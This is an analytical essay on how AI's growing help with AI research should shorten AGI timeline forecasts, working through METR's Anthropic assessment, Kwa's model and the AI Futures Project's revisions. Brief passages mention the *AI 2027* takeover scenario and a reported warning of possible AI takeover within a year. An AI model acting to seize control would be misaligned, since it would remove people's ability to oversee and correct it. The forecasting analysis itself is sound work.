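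METR needed the new tasks because models could already solve nearly all the old ones. Cotra (2026) describes this problem for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set included few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it. If a model solves nearly every task, the data can't show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

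The results are much weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

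Designing an evaluation is typical of AI researchers' work. The researcher has to notice what existing tests miss, devise one that would reveal it, and foresee how a model might pass without having the ability it is meant to measure. Philosophy is further from AI research, but grading an argument takes a similar skill, since no program can confirm that the grade is right. Together with the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, these results suggest that AI still lacks much of the research taste that separates an Automated Coder from a Superhuman AI Researcher.

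AI's judgement is improving, though. Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on tasks that are hard to score. METR found that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers there described "signs of life".

Some of the apparent acceleration may also be limited to tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these fields, and reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answer. METR's estimate of a doubled pace comes from similar tasks, so it probably overstates how fast AI is improving at other work. AGI has to do that work well too, so forecasters should assume a smaller speed-up when predicting AGI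 than when predicting an Automated Coder.

### From a faster pace to an accelerating one

The evidence for premise 1, that AI can do useful parts of AI research, is now very strong. None of METR's results on judgement count against it, because the premise requires only that AI can do some of the work. Premise 2, that research will speed up, also has strong support, at least at Anthropic. The size of the speedup is still uncertain, since the public evidence is compatible with AI having raised the pace by a tenth or having more than doubled it.

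Testing Premise 5 requires a different kind of evidence, because the premise is about how each gain affects the next. METR's main analysis gives one rate of progress before October 2025 and another after it. Comparing the two rates can show that progress got faster, but not whether it was still getting faster at the end of the period studied.

Suppose that one company's pace doubles once and stays there, while another's doubles every year. In the year after the first doubling, both make two years of progress at the old pace, and their test scores look the same. The next year, the first company again makes two years of progress and the second makes four. The feedback loop from the comment on Greenblatt's note can produce a single lasting doubling with $g$ at only 0.5, well short of an explosion.

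*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the part of METR's assessment most relevant to premise 5, and it mildly supports the premise. But the finding covers only a year, and an explosion would need many doublings. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding.

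## How far a timeline should move

How much sooner a forecaster should expect AGI depends on how far away they originally thought it was and on how the speed-up from automated AI research changes from now on.

### Distance and speed

Let $D$ be the number of years AGI would still take at the old pace, meaning the pace before AI helped. Let $s(t)$ be the pace of progress $t$ years from now, as a multiple of the old one. A year at $s = 2$ covers two years of the distance, so AGI arrives at the time $T$ when

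$$\int_0^T s(t)\,dt = D.$$

The AI Futures Project used a similar method for the takeoff in *AI 2027*. It estimated how long each step would take if people did all the research, then simulated how much AI would shorten it.

Suppose AGI is either 10 or 40 years away at the old pace, and AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues estimate for Anthropic. If the speedup stays constant, the wait falls from 10 years to 5.9, or from 40 to 23.5.

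The pace might also keep rising. A simple way to model this is to let the excess over the old pace, now 0.7, grow exponentially. Lifland and colleagues treated coding uplift this way in August 2026, when they estimated how quickly "uplift minus one" doubles and extrapolated it. If the excess in the pace doubles every year, then $s(t) = 1 + 0.7 \times 2^t$ and the condition becomes

$$T + \frac{0.7}{\ln 2}\left(2^T - 1\right) = D.$$

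This gives 3.0 years for $D = 10$ and 5.2 years for $D = 40$.

If $s$ stops growing at 3, it reaches that level after about a year and a half, when 3.4 years of the distance have been covered. The rest is covered at triple speed, so the total waits are 3.7 and 13.7 years.

| What happens to the pace | Wait if $D = 10$ | Wait if $D = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace throughout | 10 years | 40 years |
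| Starts at 1.7, but the excess halves every two years | 8.1 | 38.0 |
| Stays at 1.7 | 5.9 | 23.5 |
| Excess doubles yearly until the pace is 3 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| Excess doubles yearly until the pace is 5 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Excess doubles yearly without limit | 3.0 | 5.2 |

The distances and growth rates are illustrative. If AGI is 10 years away, it hardly matters whether the growth ever stops, because AGI arrives before the difference has time to build up. If AGI is 40 years away, the wait could be 5 years or 38, depending on the assumption about growth, and every row but the top one starts from the same 1.7.

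The shortest wait for the distant AGI also requires progress to be about 26 times as fast as it used to be by the time AGI arrives, which is a very strong assumption. A forecaster who accepts that row in effect accepts premise 5, that progress keeps accelerating, so she needs a reason to think $r$ is high enough.

There is very little evidence about how fast the excess is growing. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 by November means the excess doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the waits would be 1.4 and 2.0 years. But if the May figure was really 1.4, the excess doubled only about every 7 months. Two uncertain estimates are too few to tell these cases apart, let alone show that the growth will continue for years.

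Today's pace is also uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic and its guess about AI's share imply that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.2 to 2.6. If the pace grows no further, the nearer AGI would take 3.8 to 8.1 years, and the more distant one 15 to 32.

Finally, $D$ assumes that compute keeps growing as it did before, so slower compute growth lowers $s$. If the pace stayed at 1.7 for four years and this slowdown then halved it to 0.85, the nearer AGI would take 7.8 years. The more distant one would take 43 years, which is longer than it would have taken at the old pace without help from AI.

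### Putting the premises back in

Most forecasters don't know $D$, so they assign probabilities to several distances. Much of their uncertainty is about whether AGI is on the current technology tree and how much compute it needs.

Suppose a forecaster puts 45% on $D = 10$, because she thinks language models with a few additions may be enough. She puts 35% on $D = 40$, in case AGI needs a major discovery or far more compute than anyone can buy soon. She keeps the remaining 20% for the possibility that AGI isn't reachable at all. A second forecaster agrees with her about everything except that he puts 55% on the short distance and 25% on the long one. If the pace rises to 3 and stops there, their forecasts change as follows:

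| | 45% near, 35% far, 20% never | 55% near, 25% far, 20% never |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the old pace | 40 years | 10 years |
| Median with the speed-up | 13.7 years | 3.7 years |
| Chance of AGI within 5 years, old pace | 0% | 0% |
| Chance within 5 years, with the speed-up | 45% | 55% |
| Chance within 15 years, old pace | 45% | 55% |
| Chance within 15 years, with the speed-up | 80% | 80% |
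| Chance of AGI ever | 80% | 80% |

These probabilities are illustrative too. The first forecaster's median moved by 26 years and the second's by only 6, though both applied the same speed-up. The first forecaster's 45% falls just short of half, so her median comes only with the distant AGI. The chances of AGI within 5 or 15 years are a better guide, since the two forecasters' figures never differ by more than ten percentage points.

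A real forecast spreads $D$ over many values, but the calculation is just as easy. For any distance beyond the first few years, a pace that rises to 3 and stays there gives

$$T \approx \frac{D}{3} + 0.4.$$

The forecaster can apply this to each percentile of her old timeline. Suppose she used to put a 10% chance on AGI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 60. Her new dates are about 2, 7 and 20 years away. The late date moves by 40 years and the early one by only 3, so automated research shortens the late part of a timeline the most. It also brings forecasters closer together if they agree about the speed-up, so two people whose medians were 30 years apart end up 10 years apart.

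The 20% for "never" doesn't move, because faster research doesn't help if there is no route to AGI. A forecaster should therefore count only such cases as "never". If she thinks AGI needs a wholly new science that people might still develop in a century, she should give that case a $D$ of 100, which the same speed-up would shorten to about 34 years.

### When automation is also evidence

The calculation so far changes how fast the forecaster expects progress to go, but leaves her probabilities for the premises alone. Seeing AI do AI research might also be a reason to think that AGI is on the technology tree. Bayes' rule tells her how much to change her mind. If $E$ is what she has observed, then

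$$\frac{P(\text{on the tree} \mid E)}{P(\text{not} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{on the tree})}{P(\text{not})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{on the tree})}{P(E \mid \text{not})}.$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how strongly she would have expected the observation if AGI is on the tree, divided by how strongly she would have expected it if AGI isn't. If the two are equal, even an impressive observation gives her no evidence about the premise.

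Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.6 that AGI is on the tree. Here is what three observations would do to it, each taken alone and with made-up likelihoods:

| Observation | Chance if on the tree | Chance if not | Ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a leading company's code | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by late 2026 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
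| AI has the research taste of a top researcher by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.88 |

Automated coding should shift a timeline only slightly, because people who doubt premise 3, such as the LessWrong skeptic, mostly expected it. An AI with good research taste would be much stronger evidence, since critics think language models can't learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. If no such AI existed by 2030, the same likelihoods would lower her probability from 0.6 to about 0.45.

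The size of the speed-up is harder to judge as evidence. A doubter could have expected AI to help with code without expecting it to make progress 1.7 times as fast so soon, so a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1 seems right. Even a small shift in probabilities can move a forecaster's median a lot. Suppose the forecaster with 45% on near, 35% on far and 20% on never thinks the speed-up had a 60% chance of happening in the near case and a 40% chance in the other two. Bayes' rule then changes her probabilities to 55%, 29% and 16%. Her median, which the speed-up had already brought down from 40 years to 13.7, falls again to 3.7.

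She can use the same observation for both purposes, because a faster pace and a shorter distance differ. But she shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios for the code figures, the staff surveys and METR's assessment as if they were independent, because they are mostly different measurements of the same speed-up.

### Counting the speed-up twice

Forecasters often start from a recent trend in AI capability and then add a speedup for AI's help with research. If AI was already helping while the trend formed, they count that help twice.

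Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when AI can complete tasks about a thousand times as long as it can now, which takes ten doublings of METR's time horizon. At the older rate of one doubling every 7 months, this would take 5.8 years. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, it would take 3.0 years. If she then divides 3.0 by 1.7 to allow for automated research, she gets 1.8 years. That is too short, because the 3.6-month rate already includes whatever AI was contributing in 2026.

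The faster trend has other causes as well. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures, starting at about the time reasoning models appeared. It found none in a fourth, based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. That measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change might not have shown up. A forecaster who starts from the old trend should therefore add the effects of both reasoning models and automated research, while one who starts from the recent trend should add neither.

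She can still use the recent trend if she measures $D$ in years at the recent pace and starts $s$ at 1, so that $s$ covers only further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues do this in their simplest extrapolation, which continues the recent rate and adds nothing for more automation. This is cautious if AI's contribution is still growing.

Sometimes a trend includes only part of the speed-up from AI. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, rising steadily to 1.7 in November, a trend fitted to those six months includes an average speed-up of about 1.45. Progress in November is then about 1.17 times as fast as the trend (1.7 divided by 1.45), and a forecaster may raise the trend's pace by that factor.

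Growth in compute can lead to the same mistake. Kwa calculates that if researchers' uplift reached about 3.5 while compute grew eightfold over two years, AI research would go 5.1 times as fast. About half of that comes from the compute. But compute was already growing quickly before AI helped, and the old pace depended on that growth. So $s$ should include only the doubling in speed from uplift, plus the effect of any growth in compute beyond the usual rate.

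### Treating uplift as the pace of progress

Confusing uplift with pace can lead someone to divide a timeline by the wrong number and get a very different answer, as Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer shows. The table follows Kwa in assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that research speed varies with uplift to the power 0.55. It then adds Redwood Research's estimate that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress.

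| What the forecaster uses as $s$ | Value | Wait if $D = 10$ | Wait if $D = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | 1.3 years | 5 years |
| Researchers' uplift | 2.8 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Speed of research on algorithms | 1.8 | 5.6 | 23 |
| Overall pace of progress | 1.5 | 6.6 | 26 |

Only the last row answers the question. Kwa's own central estimate of the uplift from coding agents is a little lower, about 2.5.

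A forecaster who estimates today's pace of progress correctly can still err by assuming that a fixed uplift from AI will sustain that pace. The AI Futures Project found this mistake in its earlier model for *AI 2027*, which implied that if AI permanently doubled the output of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The project corrected this and lowered its estimates of how much early AI helps, which together delayed its forecast date for the full automation of coding by about two years.

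The standard model of software research shows why. Suppose a company's research staff doubles every year, software progress depends only on labour, and AI then quadruples the effective size of the staff, once and permanently. From that day on, the company has the labour it would otherwise have had two years later. With $\lambda = 0.6$, software at first improves 2.3 times as fast. But the company also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, and the pace gradually returns to its earlier rate. The AI help brings AGI forward by at most two years, however far away AGI is.

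| | $D = 10$ | $D = 40$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the initial pace of 2.3 | 4.3 years | 17 years |
| What the model gives | 8 years | 38 years |

Assuming that the pace will stay at 1.7 is therefore less cautious than it looks, because it means predicting that uplift will keep growing or that compute will grow faster than before.

### Speeding up every branch equally

The forecasts above apply the same $s$ whether AGI is near or far. This simplification is probably wrong, because AI helps most with work that a computer can check. If AGI is near, the remaining work is largely of this kind, such as making training more efficient or building more tasks for reinforcement learning. If AGI is 40 years away, that is probably because it requires a new idea, and no test can quickly confirm that a half-formed idea is the right one.

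A forecaster can expect AI to complete very long programming tasks soon and still doubt that it will fully automate AI research within a few years. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicted that by the end of that year AI would succeed half the time at some programming tasks that take people years or even decades. These were fairly difficult tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But it put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%.

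Suppose, then, that the pace in the near case rises to 3 as before, but in the far case AI makes the search only 1.2 times as fast. AGI in the far case now takes 33 years instead of 13.7. For the forecaster with 45% on near and 35% on far, the median is also 33 years, so assuming an equal speed-up in both cases had made her timeline about 20 years too short. The forecaster with 55% on near keeps his median of 3.7 years, and only the later part of his distribution changes.

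Kokotajlo gives a reason not to keep the branches separate forever. In December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's account of its model, he wrote that the most plausible limitations of today's AI seemed to him to be in two areas, continual learning and learning from less data. He wasn't sure that AI needed either ability to speed up research dramatically, and he expected breakthroughs of that kind to follow soon after the speedup.

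If he is right, the far case starts slowly and then catches up. With a pace of 1.2 for five years and 3 after that, the distant AGI arrives in about 16 years, not much later than under the equal speed-up. His view requires that AI that is extremely good at checkable research also becomes good at finding new ideas. METR's tests of judgement show little sign of this so far. For now, it seems sensible to assume a smaller speed-up in the far case for the next few years and to be very unsure about what comes after.

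### A model with eight inputs

A forecaster can calculate $s(t)$ from assumptions about how automation spreads instead of choosing it by hand. Thomas Kwa built a small model to do this in February 2026 and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The AI Futures Model is much larger, with 33 parameters. Kwa objected that changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the model's forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

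His model has two equations. Software efficiency $A$ improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta},$$

where $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each of these gets $1/(1-f)$ times as much labour as before. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and compute help, and $\beta$ means the same as in the standard model.

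The share of automated tasks depends on effective compute, $C \times A$:

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\dfrac{E}{CA}\right)^{v}}.$$

$E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation spreads from there. The curve is S-shaped and approaches 100% but never reaches it. Together, the two equations form a version of Good's loop.

| Input | Range or path |
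|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Slowness of automation, $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's part in research, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Returns to labour and compute together, $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| How fast ideas get harder to find, $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
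| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa calls the values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around, and says he spent about 15 hours on the whole project. He draws the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges and gets a median date of 2032 for AI that can do 99% of AI research. In most simulations, research output grows by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035.

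A rough calculation shows where 2032 comes from. It uses values from the middle of the ranges, with 37.5% of tasks automated in January 2026 and $1/v = 2.85$. Going from 37.5% to 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. Software grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Compute grows more slowly from 2029, which pushes the date back somewhat.

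This calculation leaves out any acceleration from AI's help, yet its date is within about a year of the full model's. The date therefore depends mostly on how fast effective compute was already growing and how much of it automation needs. This is consistent with Kwa's finding that the importance of labour in research hardly affects the timeline. He explains that labour, through automation, and compute are both growing fast, so progress is quick whichever matters more.

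The two inputs that matter most are $1/v$, which sets how slowly automation proceeds, and $\beta$, which sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the rough calculation, raising $1/v$ from 1.5 to 4.2 moves 99% automation from around the end of 2028 to spring 2034, even if compute growth never slows. In the full model, Kwa finds that slow automation pushes the date into 2036 by itself only if $1/v$ is above 3.6, meaning AI needs more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency to go from doing 50% of the tasks to 73%. Setting $\beta$ at 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives 2034. Getting past 2036 would generally take high values of both.

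Several of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative. He assumes that AI never automates the last few tasks and that these limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law, and he includes no separate boost from superhuman research taste. But his formula also lets compute make up for missing labour without limit, which could overstate progress.

Kwa concludes from this and similar models that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. He uses "wall" to mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to turn resources into better AI.

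That exception is larger than it sounds. The slowdown in growth is already among the model's inputs, and whether the rest of the wall exists is close to what people dispute about premises 3 and 4. The S-shaped curve assumes that enough effective compute will automate nearly every research task, including those that need judgement. No setting of the eight inputs can represent automation stalling at 80% because today's methods can't learn the remaining tasks. The model's record can't settle whether that will happen, because AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is almost no past automation to test the model on.

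AI may also be speeding up software research sooner than the model predicts. A recent estimate for November 2026 is that AI makes this research 1.7 times as fast. In the model, labour has an exponent of at most 0.35, lower than the 0.55 in Kwa's later work because $L$ counts extra workers, who help less than faster ones. With an exponent of 0.35, AI would have to multiply labour by about 4.6 to produce that speedup, which means doing 78% of the tasks. With mid-range values for the other inputs, the model doesn't reach 78% until about the end of 2027. If the estimate is right, either automation is about a year ahead of the model or labour matters more than Kwa assumed. If automation is ahead, AI should be able to do 99% of tasks before 2032.

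The model leaves out the possibility that today's methods never reach 99% automation, but a forecaster can allow for it in the same way as for AGI itself. If she gives it a 20% chance and otherwise trusts the model, the probability of reaching 99% by the model's median date falls from 50% to 40%. Her median is then the date by which 62.5% of the simulations have reached 99%. She also needs to add some time between 99% automation and AGI, because AGI has to do other jobs as well as AI research.

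## How forecasters changed their timelines in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its timelines three times in 2026 and published its reasons each time. Its revisions are therefore the best-documented case of forecasters changing their dates as AI began to speed up AI research.

### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors wrote the scenario because plenty of people said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through how events would unfold. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

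The AI Futures Model replaced the scenario's forecasting model in December 2025. It centres on a feedback loop. A company's software research depends on how fast it can code experiments, how much compute it has to run them, and how good its research taste is. AI helps with the coding and, as it improves, with the taste. More research makes software more efficient, which adds to the effective compute behind the next model. That model codes better and has better taste, so research speeds up again.

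The December version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the task length that each forecaster thought such an AI could handle. After that point, better coding matters less and less because experiment compute is the bottleneck. The speed of takeoff then depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good experiments get harder to find, which is premise 5 in another form.

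The new model predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. The AI Futures Project wrote that these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both combined the model's dates with their own judgment. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he added more than a year to account for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, but he mostly deferred to the model.

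### The April and August revisions

Their medians for the Automated Coder then moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to faster progress in programming than the two had expected. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut this to one year. The shorter target is about 1.6 doublings closer, which brings the forecast forward by roughly six months at the new rate. The faster doubling probably accounts for most of the remaining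 year.

The project also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened since. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's uplift to AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date. Part of that shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

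In August, Lifland and colleagues added two methods of dating the Automated Coder, because nobody knows what time horizon it would have. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

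$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

That gives May 2028. The advantage of this method is that the date depends little on the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The starting point and the doubling time matter more. A present uplift of 1.2 would delay the date by a year, to May 2029. A doubling time of about 3.5 months, which the surveys of Anthropic's staff implied after a correction for Mythos Preview being ahead of trend, would bring it forward to November 2027.

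Kokotajlo found it striking that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date in the full model. But he chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement shows that his beliefs were consistent with each other, which is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

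### How METR's figures became a pace of 1.7

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), it showed Anthropic's scores on the company's capabilities index rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before October 2025. That is the 1.9-fold pace. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR's guess suggests, gives

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72,$$

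in line with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues published five days later.

In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. When the project reproduced *AI 2027* in its current model, the scenario didn't reach that pace until around April 2027, so by this measure AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

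Yet in August the project had judged that AI was progressing only 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. That figure averages several measures, including benchmarks and revenue, while the November comparison covers only uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI progress. The news from Anthropic reversed the comparison on the measure where the forecasters had least expected it, since uplift had been far behind the scenario in the February grading.

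All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, their name for AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives before 2028. Kokotajlo previously gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, so his median moved earlier by about a year or more. Lifland's must have moved earlier by more than two years, since his median for the less demanding Automated Coder had been January 2030.

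### Five ways to get a date

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Median or central date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model runs that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Assume AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Assume each point on the capabilities index adds more and more uplift | July or December 2027 |
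| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

Many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so the project runs it repeatedly with different values. To get the earliest date, Lifland and colleagues discarded every run that did not match the observed pace, then looked at when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in the rest. This applies Bayes' rule, because the filter more often keeps inputs that make the observation likely. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7 by November.

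In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, and the pace was rising steeply. The forecast moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a pace of 1.2 in May, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 had climbed faster than that, and a slower climb leaves more progress to be made.

METR's tests of judgement and Kirgis and colleagues' experiment both give reason to doubt that AI had such good research taste by September. But Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. However, those tests used tasks with checkable answers, which AI does best.

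Extrapolating research taste at the recent rate requires less trust in METR's judgement. It uses the faster pace of progress regardless of its cause, so someone who thinks reinforcement learning caused all of the acceleration can still use it, provided that the faster pace lasts. It also relies on better public evidence. As 凤凰网 notes, METR published the curve behind the 1.9, while the 80% and the 1.7 depend much more on material that outsiders can't check.

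The extrapolation from staff reports gives the latest date. That date may be too early if staff exaggerate their uplift, or too late if uplift grows faster than exponentially as AI takes over the last tasks.

The central dates all fall within about a year and a half of each other. But the methods draw heavily on data from Anthropic, so if the company's recent progress was unusual or METR misread it, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

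### What a surprise should change

A forecaster who filters assumes that the model is sound and METR's figures are accurate, and so concludes that an unlikely set of inputs must be the true one. But when something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the forecaster should also suspect the model and the measurement.

Suppose she was 80% sure that the model was sound. If it is, a true pace of 1.7 or more had a 4% chance, and if it isn't, she thinks it had a 30% chance. Suppose also that an investigation like METR's would produce an estimate of about 1.7 half the time when the pace is that high, and 5% of the time when it is lower. By Bayes' rule, there is then about a one-half chance that the estimate is too high, a one-third chance that the estimate is right and the model is wrong, and a one-sixth chance that both are right, which is the case where the February 2027 date applies.

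These likelihoods are invented, and someone who trusts METR more would get a different split. A faulty model also doesn't imply a later date, because it may have predicted progress that was too slow. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion.

Before this surprise, a physicist who writes as titotal had criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027* for lacking both a strong conceptual justification and validation against existing data. He declined to offer a model of his own and recommended plans that would hold up however AI develops. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that it also used other evidence. It used other evidence again in November, when its simple extrapolations gave later dates than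 the filtered model.

Other forecasters have also treated a surprise as a reason to expect faster progress. A forecaster at Redwood Research had expected AI's time horizon on programming tasks that are easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. In April, Redwood reported that it was around 20 times as long. He concluded that AI was further along and more useful than he had thought, so he raised his expected rate of progress for the year.

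That inference is reasonable when the surprise is about what AI can do, because anyone can test a released model again. But the November surprise was about how fast one company was improving and why. It justifies forecasting an earlier date, but also a wider range of dates, and giving more weight to the simple extrapolations than to the filtered runs.

### Other forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had shortened his timeline before METR began its work there. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, May 2026) gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Clark relied mainly on public tests. On one that requires AI to reproduce the results of published papers, the best score had risen from about 22% to 96% in 15 months. On another, which requires AI to fine-tune small models, AI achieved about half the improvement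 that human researchers had.

Clark doubted that AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but thought it might not need to. In his view, most progress comes from making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. His milestone is easier to reach than the Superhuman AI Researcher, because an AI could build its successor without matching the best human team. The previous month, Redwood Research had put the chance of full automation by the same date at slightly below 30%, half of Clark's estimate.

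After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) collected several people's reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for an earlier argument that takeoff would be slow, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him for a podcast, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Christiano was warning of a serious possibility, not giving his median forecast. Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, cites him as giving a 30% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027, and himself gives around 20%.

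Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters were right to shorten their timelines in November, though he worries that some overreacted. Many of the changes looked to him like people making up for not having updated sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, so forecasters who already believed them had less reason to change their timelines.

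Karthik Tadepalli, by contrast, first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not extra compute for experiments. In Redwood Research's formula, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI. He considers such an increase very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experiments to run.

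This is a good objection to the 80%, although if Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, AI indirectly caused some of that progress too. How much of the progress came from extra compute still matters for forecasts, because a company can't keep moving compute into experiments forever.

Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that a pace of 1.7 requires. He had earlier calculated that an uplift of 7 would produce an AI-driven pace of about 1.6. In the same formula, that uplift is worth as much as an 11-fold increase in experiment compute:

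$$7^{0.55/0.45} \approx 11.$$

Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that Anthropic would then rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30%. This implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and an overall pace of about 1.1, but the 1.3 leaves out everything that GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than 1.3.

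His third piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind's public models have largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, those two companies should have pulled further ahead. He acknowledges that they may still be ahead with unreleased models.

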